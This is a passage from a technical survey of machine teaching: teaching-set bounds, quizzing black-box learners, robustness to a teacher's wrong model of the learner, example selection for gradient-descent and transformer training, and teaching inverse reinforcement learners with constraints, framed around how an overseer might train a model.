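Quizzing gives LightGBM little advantage at the 90 per cent level but cuts the data it needs by about two thirds at 99 per cent. According to Freitas Filho, this is because almost any example helps a learner that knows little, while a learner that is nearly right needs specific ones. This fits the theoretical pattern, in which a silent teacher uses most of its examples to correct the last few errors.

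Even the quizzing teacher shows more examples than necessary. In simulations with 30,001 rules, Freitas Filho tested each example in the finished set by giving the learner the set with only that example's label wrong. If no rule fits all these labels, the other examples already determine the correct one, so the teacher can drop the example. This removed 38 per cent of the examples on average. The test takes one extra round per example when there are two possible labels.

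### Fewer examples can take longer

Teaching with fewer examples does not necessarily take less time. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) gave each teacher only as long as the learner would take to train once on the full dataset. The set cover method did worse than random sampling under that limit, because it adds a few examples at a time and the learner has to retrain after each addition. Suppose training time grows with the square of the number of examples and the limit is a million units. A teacher who adds one example per round can build a training set on the order of 100 examples, while one who doubles the set each round can reach the order of 1,000.

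Filho and colleagues' alternative doubles the training set in each round. About a fifth of the new examples are ones the current model gets wrong, and the rest are random. The random examples keep the training data close to the distribution the model will face, whereas using only mistakes would skew the data. Across five kinds of learner and 20 datasets, this method consistently outperformed the set cover method and random doubling.

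The procedure also needs more judgements as the model improves, because mistakes become harder to find. For a model with 10,000 training examples and 99 per cent accuracy, it marks about 208,000 answers to choose the next 10,000 examples. These experiments use labelled datasets, so marking takes only computing time. An overseer who had to judge each answer would make about 20 judgements for every example added.

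### Learners that are easier than the worst case

The original theorem assumes that the learner can represent the target, and allows it to always return the least helpful rule that fits. The teacher also needs an upper bound on the size of H. Cicalese and colleagues removed the need for this bound by starting with a low guess and squaring it whenever the algorithm fails. They then changed the assumptions about the learner. The results below hold with high probability and omit constant factors. Here n is the number of rules in H, m is the number of inputs and t is the size of the smallest teaching set.

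| How the learner behaves | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Returns any fitting rule | t · log m · log n |
| Cannot represent the target; returns a rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples | t_k · log m · log(m + n) |
| Moves to a fitting rule close to its current one | t · log n · (log e + log log n) |
| Returns a batch of randomly chosen fitting rules | t · log(m + n) |

When the learner can't represent the target, the teacher aims for the best rule available, which makes k mistakes over all the inputs. The teacher must show that each worse rule gets at least k + 1 examples wrong, and t_k is the size of the smallest set of examples that does this. The teacher doesn't know k at the start but can work it out along the way. If the learner returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples and still gets three of them wrong, then every rule in H gets at least three wrong. If those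 three are also the learner's only mistakes on the full set of inputs, the teacher can stop, because no further example would improve the result.

A learner that changes smoothly is easier to teach if it starts nearly right. In the table, e is the number of mistakes its first rule makes. Each new rule stays close to the previous one, so the learner cannot suddenly make many new mistakes, and the teacher can concentrate weight on relatively few inputs from the start. For a learner that begins with 16 mistakes among 2^20 inputs and has about as many rules as inputs, a factor of 20 in the bound falls to about 8. The learner need not choose the closest rule, but the guarantee weakens as its choices get further from the closest one and disappears if the new rule can be 1.5 times as far away. No efficient teacher can match this bound for a learner that picks the worst fitting rule, unless a widely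 held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The learner that returns random fitting rules gives the teacher the most information. In each round, the teacher asks for a batch of these rules and shows the example that the largest number get wrong. A greedy teacher who knows H would do the same with the complete list of rivals. The batch must contain on the order of t · log(m + n) rules. When H has more rules than there are inputs, the number of examples needed is the best that any efficient teacher can guarantee, even one who knows H, unless P equals NP. So a representative sample of what the learner might do can replace knowledge of its hypothesis class. An overseer could train several copies of a model from different random starting weights, but nothing guarantees that they would sample the possible rules evenly.

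### When watching the learner helps a teacher who knows it

In all these results, quizzing makes up for the teacher not knowing H. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) examines whether quizzing also helps a teacher who already knows the learner's starting rule, its preferences among rules, and H. The paper compares a teacher who sees the learner's current rule before choosing each example with one who fixes the whole sequence in advance.

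If the learner may adopt any rule that fits the examples, seeing its current rule doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case, because the teacher still has to eliminate every other rule. The same is true if the learner ranks all the rules in a fixed order and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits. The teacher then has to eliminate every other rule ranked as high as the target or higher, whatever rule the learner currently holds.

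Chen and colleagues show that watching the learner can help a teacher only if the learner's preferences depend on its current rule and sometimes leave it indifferent between several next rules. If there were no such ties, a teacher who knew the preferences could predict every move without watching. When a tie occurs, the teacher can see which rule the learner adopted and choose the next example accordingly.

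In one case, the learner's rule is one or two rectangles on a grid, and the learner generally prefers to move as few edges as possible. If its starting rule covers s cells, a teacher who cannot watch the learner needs more examples than one who can, by a factor that grows at least as fast as s/log s. For 1,000 cells, that ratio is about 100, ignoring constants. In another case, the target is a single point on an n-by-n grid, and each example rules out only one point. The learner then moves to the nearest point still available. Here a teacher who cannot watch needs at least on the order of n more examples than one who can.

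## A teacher whose picture of the learner is partly wrong

A teacher who knows nothing about H can make up for it by quizzing the learner. An overseer is more likely to have a fairly detailed picture of how a model learns, with some details wrong. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) worked out which of these mistakes matter. Their teacher plans all the examples in advance from a flawed picture of the learner and never checks the result.

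### A learner that keeps scores

The learner gives every rule in H a score. The starting scores, called the prior, add up to 1. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Rules that fit the example keep their scores. To answer a question, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. If η is 1, a single contradiction eliminates a rule, as in a version space. With a lower η, a wrong rule's score shrinks gradually.

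The teacher wants the learner's expected error to be at most ε, and keeps adding examples until

Σ score(h) · error(h) ≤ ε · prior(target)

where the sum runs over all the rules and error(h) is the share of inputs that rule h gets wrong. Since no example contradicts the target, the total score never falls below the target's starting score, and this condition guarantees an error of at most ε.

The simplest case has two rules, the target and a rival that is wrong on every input. Suppose both start with the same score, η is 0.5, and ε is 0.001. Each example halves the rival's score, so a teacher who knows these values gives ten examples, which reduce the rival's score to 1/1,024 of the target's, just below ε. The table shows the outcome when the teacher has one of the values wrong.

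| What the teacher assumes | Examples given | Learner's actual error |
|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 10 | 0.1% |
| Rival starts with 40% of the score, not 50% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Rival starts with 60% of the score | 11 | 0.05% |
| η is 0.6, not 0.5 | 8 | 0.4% |
| η is 0.4 | 14 | 0.006% |
| η is 0.9 | 3 | 11% |
| η is 0.1 | 66 | practically zero |

A 20 per cent error in the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior changes the teaching set by at most one example. The same relative error in the teacher's estimate of the learning rate can quadruple the learner's error or add four unnecessary examples.

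### Mistakes about the prior

Devidze and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the prior generally do little harm. If each of the teacher's estimates lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true starting score, the learner's error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁). Errors of 20 per cent either way therefore raise the bound from ε to 1.5ε. The teaching set is no larger than the one a fully informed teacher would need to reach an error of ε/1.5. The prior enters each score only once, so a mistake in it does not grow as the teacher adds examples.

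Larger mistakes can require more examples. If the rival starts with 1,000 times the target's score but the teacher assumes the two scores are equal, the learner is still wrong about half the time after ten examples, and the teacher would have to give ten more. The theorem also gives no useful bound when the teacher has overlooked a rule, because the teacher in effect gives that rule a starting score of zero, which makes δ₁ equal to 1 and the bound infinite.

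### Why mistakes about the learning rate grow

Each example applies the learning rate to the scores again, so an error in the teacher's estimate of the rate compounds. If the teacher assumes 0.6 and the true rate is 0.5, the rival's score after one example is 1.25 times what the teacher calculated. It is about 6 times the calculated score after eight examples and about 1,000 times after 31.

Devidze and colleagues use this growth to prove that, for an overestimate of any size, some learner will have an error of about one half after teaching. Their proof gives the rival such a high starting score that teaching takes many examples. For the rates 0.5 and 0.6, the rival starts with about two billion times the target's score. The teacher calculates that 31 examples will reduce this to a thousandth of the target's score, but the two scores end up about equal.

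If the teacher underestimates the rate, the learner reaches the target but the teaching set is too large. In some cases, the teacher gives as many examples as a fully informed teacher would need to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

A teacher who is wrong about the learning rate can misjudge which examples are most useful and when to stop. Devidze and colleagues found in simulations that stopping at the wrong point caused most of the harm. They suggest that the teacher measure the learner's progress to decide when to stop. In the case with two billion to one, a few quiz questions after the 31st example would show that the learner was still wrong about half the time, and ten more examples would complete the teaching.

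Measuring progress also takes a lot of work when the permitted error is small. To be 95 per cent confident that a learner's error is below 0.001, a teacher who asks random questions needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and may have to judge each one.

### Mistakes about features, and missing labels

The teacher may also be wrong about how the learner represents the inputs, in which case a rule may label some examples differently than the teacher expects. In the two-rule case, suppose that the rival rule, applied to the learner's own features, fits three of the ten examples. Only the other seven halve the rival's score, so the learner's error is 0.8 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

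Devidze and colleagues limit this damage with a smoothness condition, under which moving each example by at most δ in feature space changes any rule's labels for at most λδ examples. The error bound then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η)^(λδ), which is 8 if η = 0.5 and λδ = 3. Without the condition, a slight shift could carry many examples across a rule's boundary. The theorem also excludes η = 1, because a learner that eliminates rules after one contradiction could discard the target rule over a single misperceived example.

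Even under these conditions, the guarantee can be weak. The bound includes the teacher's error in estimating how often each rule is wrong, divided by the target's starting score. If 67 rules start with equal scores, an error of one percentage point in those estimates adds at least 67 percentage points to the bound.

A teacher who has labels for only a random sample of the inputs can still reduce the learner's error, but may need more examples. In one of the paper's illustrations, two examples near the boundary are enough to teach the target, but a teacher whose sample lacks them needs six.

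Devidze and colleagues tested all four kinds of mistake on simulated learners that had to tell moths from butterflies in 160 images, each represented by a point on a plane. The learner had 67 rules with equal starting scores, η was 0.5 and ε was 0.001. The researchers varied errors in the prior up to 80 per cent and in the learning rate up to 0.4 either way, added noise to the features, and withheld labels for up to half the images. For comparison, three teachers chose examples at random, giving 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as many as the optimal set.

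They plot the results alongside those of the random teachers, and report that planned teaching was robust to errors in the prior, noisy features and missing labels. The theorem for the prior predicts the first of these, since even errors of 80 per cent in the prior allow an error of at most 0.009. The robustness to noisy features depends more on the dataset, because these images happen to satisfy the smoothness condition. But overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the teaching set very large.

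### Choosing examples for gradient descent

Neural networks adjust weights rather than scores for a list of rules. Devidze and colleagues note that Yeo and colleagues had already observed a similar sensitivity to the learning rate in learners trained by gradient descent. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied how to choose examples for such learners one at a time. Their learner is a linear model with weights w. After each example, it calculates the gradient g of its loss, which is the direction in which its error on that example grows fastest, and moves the opposite way:

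new w = w − αg

Here α is the step size. Programmers usually call it the learning rate too, but it plays a different part from η. The most knowledgeable teacher knows α, the learner's features, its current weights and the target weights w\*. This teacher can calculate how each possible example would change the squared distance to the target:

|new w − w\*|² = |w − w\*|² + α²|g|² − 2α(w − w\*)·g

Liu and colleagues call |g|² the difficulty of the example and (w − w\*)·g its usefulness. The teacher picks the example that minimizes α² times the difficulty minus 2α times the usefulness.

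Suppose the learner has a single weight, now at 0, the target weight is 1, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. An example with input x and the correct label closes a fraction αx² of the gap. With x = 1, the weight moves a tenth of the way to the target. With x = 3.16, it lands almost exactly on the target. With x = 5, it overshoots to 2.5, further from the target than it started.

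Gradients are usually large at the start of training, so the teacher begins with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. When Liu and colleagues gave the learner the same selected examples in random order, it converged more slowly.

If the teacher can construct any example up to a certain size, and the loss function meets certain conditions, each example shrinks the distance to the target by at least a constant factor. Reaching a distance of ε then takes on the order of log(1/ε) examples. If each example halves the distance, ten are enough to reduce it to a thousandth. Random examples usually reach ε at a rate on the order of 1/ε², which is a million examples for ε = 0.001, ignoring constants. But far fewer random examples can be enough when the labels contain no noise. In the one-weight case, an example with x = 1 always removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so 66 of them reduce it to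 a thousandth.

An overseer who selects from an existing dataset has less freedom. Liu and colleagues prove a similar speed-up for a teacher who can only rescale existing examples, if the dataset contains examples pointing in enough different directions. They also give a condition under which the fully informed teacher is never slower than one who picks examples at random.

Errors in the step size can make this kind of teaching fail. Suppose the teacher of the one-weight learner assumes that α is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. The supposedly perfect example, x = 3.16, moves the weight from 0 to 2, then back to 0, and so on indefinitely. If α is really 0.25, the gap between the weight and its target grows by half at each step. If α is only 0.05, the gap halves each time and the learner still converges. Underestimating the step size is the worse mistake here, whereas overestimating η left the score-keeping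 learner with a high error. The teacher sees the weight after every step, but this helps only if the teacher uses it to correct α. When α is really 0.2, one step is enough to correct it, because the weight moves twice as far as predicted.

The fully informed teacher is not a realistic model of an overseer, because anyone who knew the target weights could copy them into the network. Liu and colleagues also designed two teachers who need less information. The first replaces an example's usefulness with the learner's loss on it minus the target's loss. For a convex loss, the true usefulness is at least as large as this difference, and the teacher can calculate it from outputs alone. The second uses its own features to train an imitation of the learner on the learner's outputs, and chooses examples for the imitation.

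The teacher that relied on loss differences and the one that imitated the learner both generally sped up training in tests on artificial data, handwritten digits and the final layer of an image classifier. The first did poorly with a support vector machine when it used different features from the learner. The imitating teacher also used different features from the learner on the digits, but was almost as fast there as the fully informed teacher.

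### Reading a learner through different features

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) analyses this mismatch of features in more detail. It assumes that a fixed, unknown linear map converts the teacher's description of an input into the learner's. The teacher can't see the learner's weights but can ask the learner quiz questions.

Suppose the teacher describes each input by two numbers, a and b. The learner outputs 3 for the input (1, 0) and −2 for the input (0, 1). The teacher can then predict that the learner will output 3a − 2b for any input, whatever features the learner uses internally. With d features, d suitable questions are enough. If the learner reports every negative output as zero, the teacher needs up to 2d questions, because it may have to ask about both an input and its opposite.

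These questions require no judgements, unlike those in *Teaching a black-box learner*, because the teacher only records the learner's answers. The teacher does need to know the target, but only in terms of its own features.

A teacher that can predict the learner's current answers may still be wrong about how the learner will change. If the map between the teacher's features and the learner's preserves lengths and angles, the teacher's copy of the learner changes exactly as the learner does, and one round of d questions is enough, where d is the number of features. Otherwise the teacher has to repeat the same d questions before each example. For 24 features and 100 examples, that means 2,400 questions instead of 24.

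A mismatch in features changes the effective step size. If the learner's version of a feature is twice as large as the teacher's, the corresponding weight moves four times as fast in the teacher's terms. So an overseer who knows the exact step size but is wrong about the features can still misjudge how far an example will move the model.

The teacher can also measure the learner's step size. Liu and colleagues estimate the learner's weights, give it one random example, and estimate the weights again. If each estimate takes m questions, the total is 2m + 1 samples. For a learner that has 24 features and gives numerical answers, m is 24 and the total is 49.

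The teacher must ask many more questions when the learner's answers are less informative. If the learner returns only a label, the number of questions for each estimate grows roughly with d² instead of d. The teacher must also know the overall size of the weights, since doubling them all would leave every label unchanged. Rough estimates also waste teaching examples. In one case that Liu and colleagues analyse, the estimates improve too slowly during teaching, and the number of examples rises to the order of 1/ε², the usual rate for random teaching.

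If the learner's weights drift at random, as when a student forgets, a teacher who knows only the starting weights loses the exponential speed-up. A teacher who keeps asking the learner questions can retain it.

In a test on handwritten 7s and 9s, the teacher and the learner used different sets of 24 features, and the learner answered only with labels. The teacher that quizzed the learner performed about as well as a fully informed one. It did better early in training and worse later, as its estimation errors began to matter.

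### Evidence from mismatched grids

Liu and colleagues' teacher corrects for the mismatch by asking questions. In the grid experiments described earlier, Sucholutsky and colleagues measured what happens without this correction. Their simulated learners gave each item the label of the nearest example. When the rate of labelling errors was held fixed and was not too high, these learners were more accurate if the teacher's grid was closer to their own.

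The human results are weaker evidence for the trade-off between alignment and accuracy. The teachers in that study chose their examples with perfect labels, and the researchers simulated the labelling errors afterwards. Each version of the task also had only six levels of alignment. When the categories filled columns of a blank grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which could easily be due to chance. With pictures of dinosaurs in the same arrangement, the correlation was 0.86.

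In a further simulation, Sucholutsky and colleagues assigned 1,000 learners to teachers from a pool of up to 30. The learners averaged 33 per cent accuracy with random teachers and 37 per cent with the most accurate teacher. Assigning teachers by both accuracy and alignment raised the average to 38 per cent, and the best possible assignment reached 43 per cent. The gain from considering alignment was small, about one standard error.

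A teacher who could work out how a learner saw the grid removed the mismatch completely when there was only one learner. This advantage shrank quickly as the class grew, because the same examples had to suit learners with different grids. An overseer who trains a single model is in the more favourable position of a teacher with one learner.

### Teaching attention-based networks

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers rely on attention, which weighs the elements of a sequence by their relevance to one another. The theory tracks the function that the network computes rather than its weights. The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one input changes the network's output on another.

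Zhang and colleagues argue that this kernel approaches a fixed form as training continues. If so, the network would behave like a learner for which a simple greedy rule works, namely giving it the examples on which its output is furthest from the right answer. They derive this mainly for a network with a single attention layer. To check it on a larger network, they tracked the kernel for ten training examples in a vision transformer. The kernel came close to its predicted form within 50 of the 800 passes through the data and changed little after about 200.

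They then fine-tuned three language models of about seven billion parameters on mathematics, programming and conversation. Each model saw the full dataset on the first of five passes and only the 70 per cent of examples with the highest loss after that. Average training time fell from 246 to 213 minutes for LLaMA 2, from 204 to 180 for Mistral and from 228 to 201 for Gemma, a reduction of 12 to 13 per cent. Scores rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's score went from 69.1 to 71.3.

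Training a vision model from scratch took 980 minutes instead of 1,234, which is 20.6 per cent less. The model's image classification accuracy barely changed, from 92.2 to 92.3 per cent, and its depth estimation score rose from 52.1 to 57.2.

Most of the time saved comes from using fewer examples. A version that selected examples at random was slightly faster, at 966 minutes, but its classification accuracy was only 88.6 per cent. Choosing examples by their loss preserved the accuracy. Random sampling weighted towards difficult examples worked better than taking only the most difficult ones. Filho and colleagues found something similar when they mixed mistakes with random examples.

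The method reduces computation but not the number of judgements needed, because calculating the loss on an example requires the correct answer, and the language models saw every labelled example at least once. The teacher applies the selection rule using only the network's outputs and the labels, without looking inside the network. The theory of how the network changes is used only to justify the rule.

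### Which knowledge an overseer should look for

These results suggest that an overseer gains more from knowing how strongly an example changes a model, and which features the model uses, than from knowing which rules it favours before training. Update strength and features affect what the model learns from each example, so mistakes about them can accumulate, while a mistake about the starting scores enters the calculation once.

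In a network, the counterpart of η is how much a given example weakens a particular wrong rule. This depends on the optimiser's step size, which the developer already knows, and on the network's features, which researchers have begun to read from language models before training them.

This ranking is fairly reliable for the learners in the theorems, which either keep scores for a known list of rules or are linear models. It is less certain for a large network because its features change during training, so no fixed map connects them to the overseer's features.

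The most dangerous mistake also may not be the one that most requires interpretability to prevent. For a linear learner with numerical outputs, the teacher can measure the step size with one example and two rounds of questions. For the score-keeping learner, the teacher can avoid most of the damage by checking progress before stopping. Knowing how the model changes is more useful when the overseer can't measure progress, for instance because nobody knows the right answers or the failures are too rare to appear in tests.

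The starting scores become decisive when a wrong rule agrees with the target on every case the overseer can label but differs from it elsewhere, because no example then lowers the wrong rule's score. If the wrong rule starts with 60 per cent of the total and the target with 40, the wrong rule still has 60 per cent after a million examples. The overseer can predict the model's behaviour on the remaining cases only by knowing that figure.

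## Demonstrating a task to a learner with its own preferences

An overseer who wants a model to do a task with many steps, such as driving a car, can demonstrate the task instead of labelling inputs one by one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner assumes the demonstrator is pursuing a goal and infers a reward function, which gives each situation a value. It then works out how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, and the learner has to find the weights, such as −10 for hitting a pedestrian and −0.5 for driving on grass. Once it has found them, it can also drive on roads that weren't in the demonstrations.

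### The fewest demonstrations that fix behaviour

Infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour. Doubling every reward weight, for instance, never changes which route is best. The teacher in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) therefore looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that leaves only those rewards under which its own behaviour is optimal, rather than trying to convey the exact reward.

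Each time the teacher takes action a in situation s rather than an alternative b, the learner can infer an inequality:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) is the amount of each feature that follows, on average, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later steps counting for less. In one example, the teacher crosses a small grid of white and grey cells to reach a corner. From one starting cell, the best route is a detour around a grey cell. If the detour crosses three white cells and the direct route crosses only the grey one, the demonstration shows that a grey cell is at least as bad as three white cells (ignoring the discount for later steps). A demonstration from a different starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white, which the first demonstration already implies.

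Choosing demonstrations is therefore another set cover problem, with inequalities in place of rival rules. The teacher lists the inequalities that the optimal behaviour implies, discards any that follow from the others, and greedily chooses demonstrations to cover the rest.

Brown and Niekum tested this set-cover method on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. It chose 17 state-action pairs on average, each showing the right move in one cell. The learner then took a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of cells and lost 0.001 in reward. An older method by Cakmak and Lopes picks the demonstrations that most shrink the space of possible weights. Its most accurate version stopped after about eight pairs, and the learner then took a wrong action in 19 per cent of cells. That version took nearly three hours per grid, compared with one second for set cover.

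The older method stops too early partly because of ties. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the possible weights must lie on a flat slice of the space. A slice has no volume, so the method stops even though many different rewards remain possible.

The set cover teacher has to know which features the learner uses, but not which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations it will choose. Brown and Niekum's guarantee covers several standard learning algorithms.

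### When the best route teaches the wrong thing

This guarantee assumes that the learner will maximise the reward it infers. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh et al., 2019) considers learners that also have preferences or constraints. For example, a car's autopilot might prefer motorways for safety while the teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route. A learner-agnostic teacher ignores such preferences and demonstrates the optimal behaviour, whereas a learner-aware teacher chooses the demonstrations that will lead that learner to the highest reward it can reach.

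The example is a grid containing stars worth 1 and pluses worth 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as the learner collects them, so the best behaviour is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner dislikes green cells, and the probability that it is next to one must not exceed 10 per cent. Within that limit, it matches the demonstrated mix of objects as closely as it can.

A simplified calculation, which ignores travel time and assumes that every star is next to a green cell, shows what goes wrong. The agnostic teacher demonstrates only stars, but the learner can spend at most 10 per cent of its time on them. Spending the rest on pluses would take it further from the demonstration, which contained none. The closest match is therefore 10 per cent stars and nothing else, which earns 0.1 per step. A learner-aware teacher demonstrates 10 per cent stars and 90 per cent pluses, which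 the learner can copy exactly to earn 0.91 per step. As with the ridge regression learner that needed a false example, the most effective demonstration differs from the behaviour the teacher would ideally want.

Tschiatschek and colleagues' first theorem gives the value of knowing the learner's constraints as the difference between two rewards:

(highest reward among the behaviours the learner allows) − (reward of the allowed behaviour closest to the optimal one)

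This difference is never negative, and it is zero if the constraints allow the optimal behaviour. In the simplified grid it is 0.81. If the learner refused to go near green cells at all, it would earn nothing under the agnostic teacher, which ignores the constraints, when it could have earned 0.9.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

In classification, a teacher who doesn't know the learner can usually compensate with more examples. The same is true when demonstrating a task if the learner has no constraints. Tschiatschek and colleagues show that if the demonstrations reflect the optimal behaviour to within ε, and the learner matches them to within ε, the learner's reward is within 2ε of the best possible. Adding demonstrations makes them reflect the optimal behaviour more closely.

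The theorem for constrained learners already assumes that the teacher conveys the optimal behaviour exactly, as if through unlimited demonstrations. In the simplified grid, a million more visits to stars would only make the learner more certain to settle on 10 per cent stars and nothing else.

The failure depends on how the learner responds to a demonstration it can't follow. A learner that knew a plus was worth 0.9 could decide to collect pluses without seeing anyone do it. But optimal demonstrations may not reveal this value. A teacher who always goes to a star shows that stars are worth more than pluses, but not whether pluses are worth collecting when stars are off limits. Brown and Niekum's set cover teacher wouldn't show this either, because the optimal behaviour is the same whether a plus is worth 0.9 or 0.1. Similarly, an overseer who demonstrates only ideal behaviour gives little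 guidance to a model that cannot or will not produce it.

Other kinds of feedback can fill this gap. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations with judgements about which of two courses of action is better. A comparison can rank two options that are both far from optimal, such as collecting pluses and standing still. They prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller range of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations. But when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smaller range, because each one implies many inequalities that the reward must satisfy and a comparison implies only one.

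Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. For example, a learner can't find out how bad it is to hit a pedestrian from feedback on roads without pedestrians. Their teacher therefore selects environments that provide different inequalities, then selects feedback within them. With the same budget, this led to better performance in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

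### What the constraints cost in experiments

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the two kinds of teacher on ten random 100-cell grids, which also contained dots worth 0.2. They placed green cells at or near the stars and yellow cells near the pluses. Five learners had increasingly demanding preferences about how far to stay from these cells. The table gives the average total reward each learner earned after teaching.

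| What the learner avoids | Agnostic teacher | Aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green cells and those next to them | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Green cells within a distance of 2, and yellow cells | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| The same, plus cells next to yellow ones | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Green and yellow cells within a distance of 2 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

A fully informed teacher cannot remove the learner's preferences, so the rewards in the last column still fall as the learner avoids more of the grid. But the agnostic teacher loses almost all of the reward as soon as the learner avoids the areas around the stars.

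These learners could violate their preferences for a penalty, and they gave their preferences twice as much weight as matching the teacher. When matching the teacher instead counted twice as much as the preferences, the second learner in the table earned 8.14 from the agnostic teacher, slightly more than from the aware one, but the third learner still earned only 0.01. When matching counted ten times as much, the agnostic teacher did as well as the aware one with all five learners. An overseer can therefore safely ignore weak preferences, but needs to know something about the learner to tell that they are weak.

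### Inferring the constraints from the learner's behaviour

A teacher that doesn't know the learner's constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than the agnostic teacher. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore designed two adaptive teachers that observe how the learner responds to each round of demonstrations. Both can start by demonstrating the optimal behaviour.

The first adaptive teacher tracks every mix of objects that the learner might still accept. If the learner stops short of the demonstrated mix, the teacher rules out every mix further in that direction and demonstrates the best one that remains. In the simplified grid, the learner responds to a demonstration of 100 per cent stars with 10 per cent stars. The teacher concludes that the learner will accept no more than 10 per cent, demonstrates 10 per cent stars and 90 per cent pluses, and finishes in the second round.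 The inference is sound because the learner always chooses the acceptable mix closest to the one demonstrated, and any blend of two acceptable mixes is also acceptable.

The second adaptive teacher starts from what the learner currently does and moves its demonstration as far as possible in the direction that increases reward. In the simplified grid, each round closes nearly half of the remaining gap, so the learner's reward rises from 0.1 to 0.48, then to 0.69, and continues towards 0.91.

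When the first teacher stops, the learner's reward is within the chosen tolerance of what a fully informed teacher would achieve. With m linear inequalities describing the constraints and d reward features, the teacher needs at most on the order of m^d rounds. For six inequalities and three kinds of object as features, that is 216 rounds, ignoring constants. The second teacher's bound grows roughly in inverse proportion to the tolerance, and does not grow exponentially with the number of features. It requires that the teacher can always find a sufficiently better behaviour to demonstrate.

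The researchers compared both adaptive teachers with three others: one who knew the constraints, one who ignored them, and a conservative one who assumed that the learner had all six of the preferences in the study. The learner in the main test avoided only the green cells and those next to them, this time with a strict limit. Both adaptive teachers clearly outperformed the conservative teacher and the one who ignored the constraints, and quickly approached the reward achieved by the teacher who knew them. The first adaptive teacher's learner did slightly better after three rounds than at the end, because approximation errors in the learner's responses misled the teacher in later rounds. The second adaptive teacher's learner kept improving.

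The conservative teacher's demonstrations are easy for the learner to follow but miss rewards it would have accepted. The earlier table suggests how much reward this can lose. A learner with all six preferences earned 1.30 even from a teacher who knew them, while one that avoided only the areas around green cells could earn 7.20.

### Teaching from one observed run at a time

Both adaptive teachers see the learner's average behaviour exactly, which in practice would require many observations. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a teacher that doesn't know how the learner updates its weights and has to estimate its average behaviour by testing it in a driving simulator with 40 short roads. After every five demonstrations, the teacher watches 200 test drives, five on each road.

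Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allowed only one test drive per demonstration in a similar simulator. In each round, their teacher does three things:

1. Choose the road on which the current estimate of the learner's behaviour could be most seriously wrong, and watch the learner drive it once.
2. Update the estimate using only that drive.
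3. Demonstrate the drive that is most likely under the target behaviour relative to its likelihood under the learner's estimated behaviour.

The third step comes from *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) and doesn't require knowing the learner's update rule. The table shows how many rounds each teacher needed, averaged over 16 runs, to bring the learner's expected reward within 2, 1 and 0.5 of the best possible. For comparison, hitting a car carries a penalty of 5.

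| What the teacher knows about the learner | Within 2 | Within 1 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; gives random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One drive per round, on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One drive per round, on a road the teacher chooses | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Its exact behaviour in every round | 5 | 11 | 27 |

One well-chosen drive per round eliminates between 68 and 73 per cent of the extra rounds needed by a teacher with no knowledge of the learner. A drive on a random road eliminates 27 per cent of them at the loosest threshold and 68 per cent at the strictest. Choosing the road well therefore matters most early in teaching.

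Zayanov and colleagues also tested a teacher whose estimation methods assumed the learner's behaviour never changed. This teacher needed 31, 54 and 102 rounds, more than the teacher who gave random demonstrations with no estimate of the learner. It did well for the first six rounds, but then combined old drives with new ones although the learner had changed in between.

They left out Brown and Niekum's set cover teacher because it had done no better than random demonstrations in earlier tests in this simulator. That teacher selects a set of demonstrations without considering their order or the learner's progress, whereas this learner adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration.

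The learner in these tests had no constraints, so even random demonstrations eventually brought it to every threshold. Kamalaruban and colleagues found a case in which more teaching did not help. Their teacher preferred the carpool lane but avoided it when police were present. The learner's reward function could only add a fixed value for the lane to a fixed value for police, so it could not express this rule. The adaptive teacher kept choosing the road where the learner's performance was furthest from its own, which was always the one with the carpool lane and police. The learner made no progress there and learned less about the other roads, so it did worse overall than under random demonstrations. With squared terms in its reward function, the learner could learn the rule, and the adaptive teacher was again much faster than random demonstrations.

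## Where the bounds stop applying to trained networks

Most of the theorems assume that H contains the target, and the learner that could not express the carpool rule violated that assumption. Some setting of a large language model's weights would probably produce the behaviour an overseer wants, but training may never find it. The relevant set is therefore the rules that training can reach, which nobody can list.

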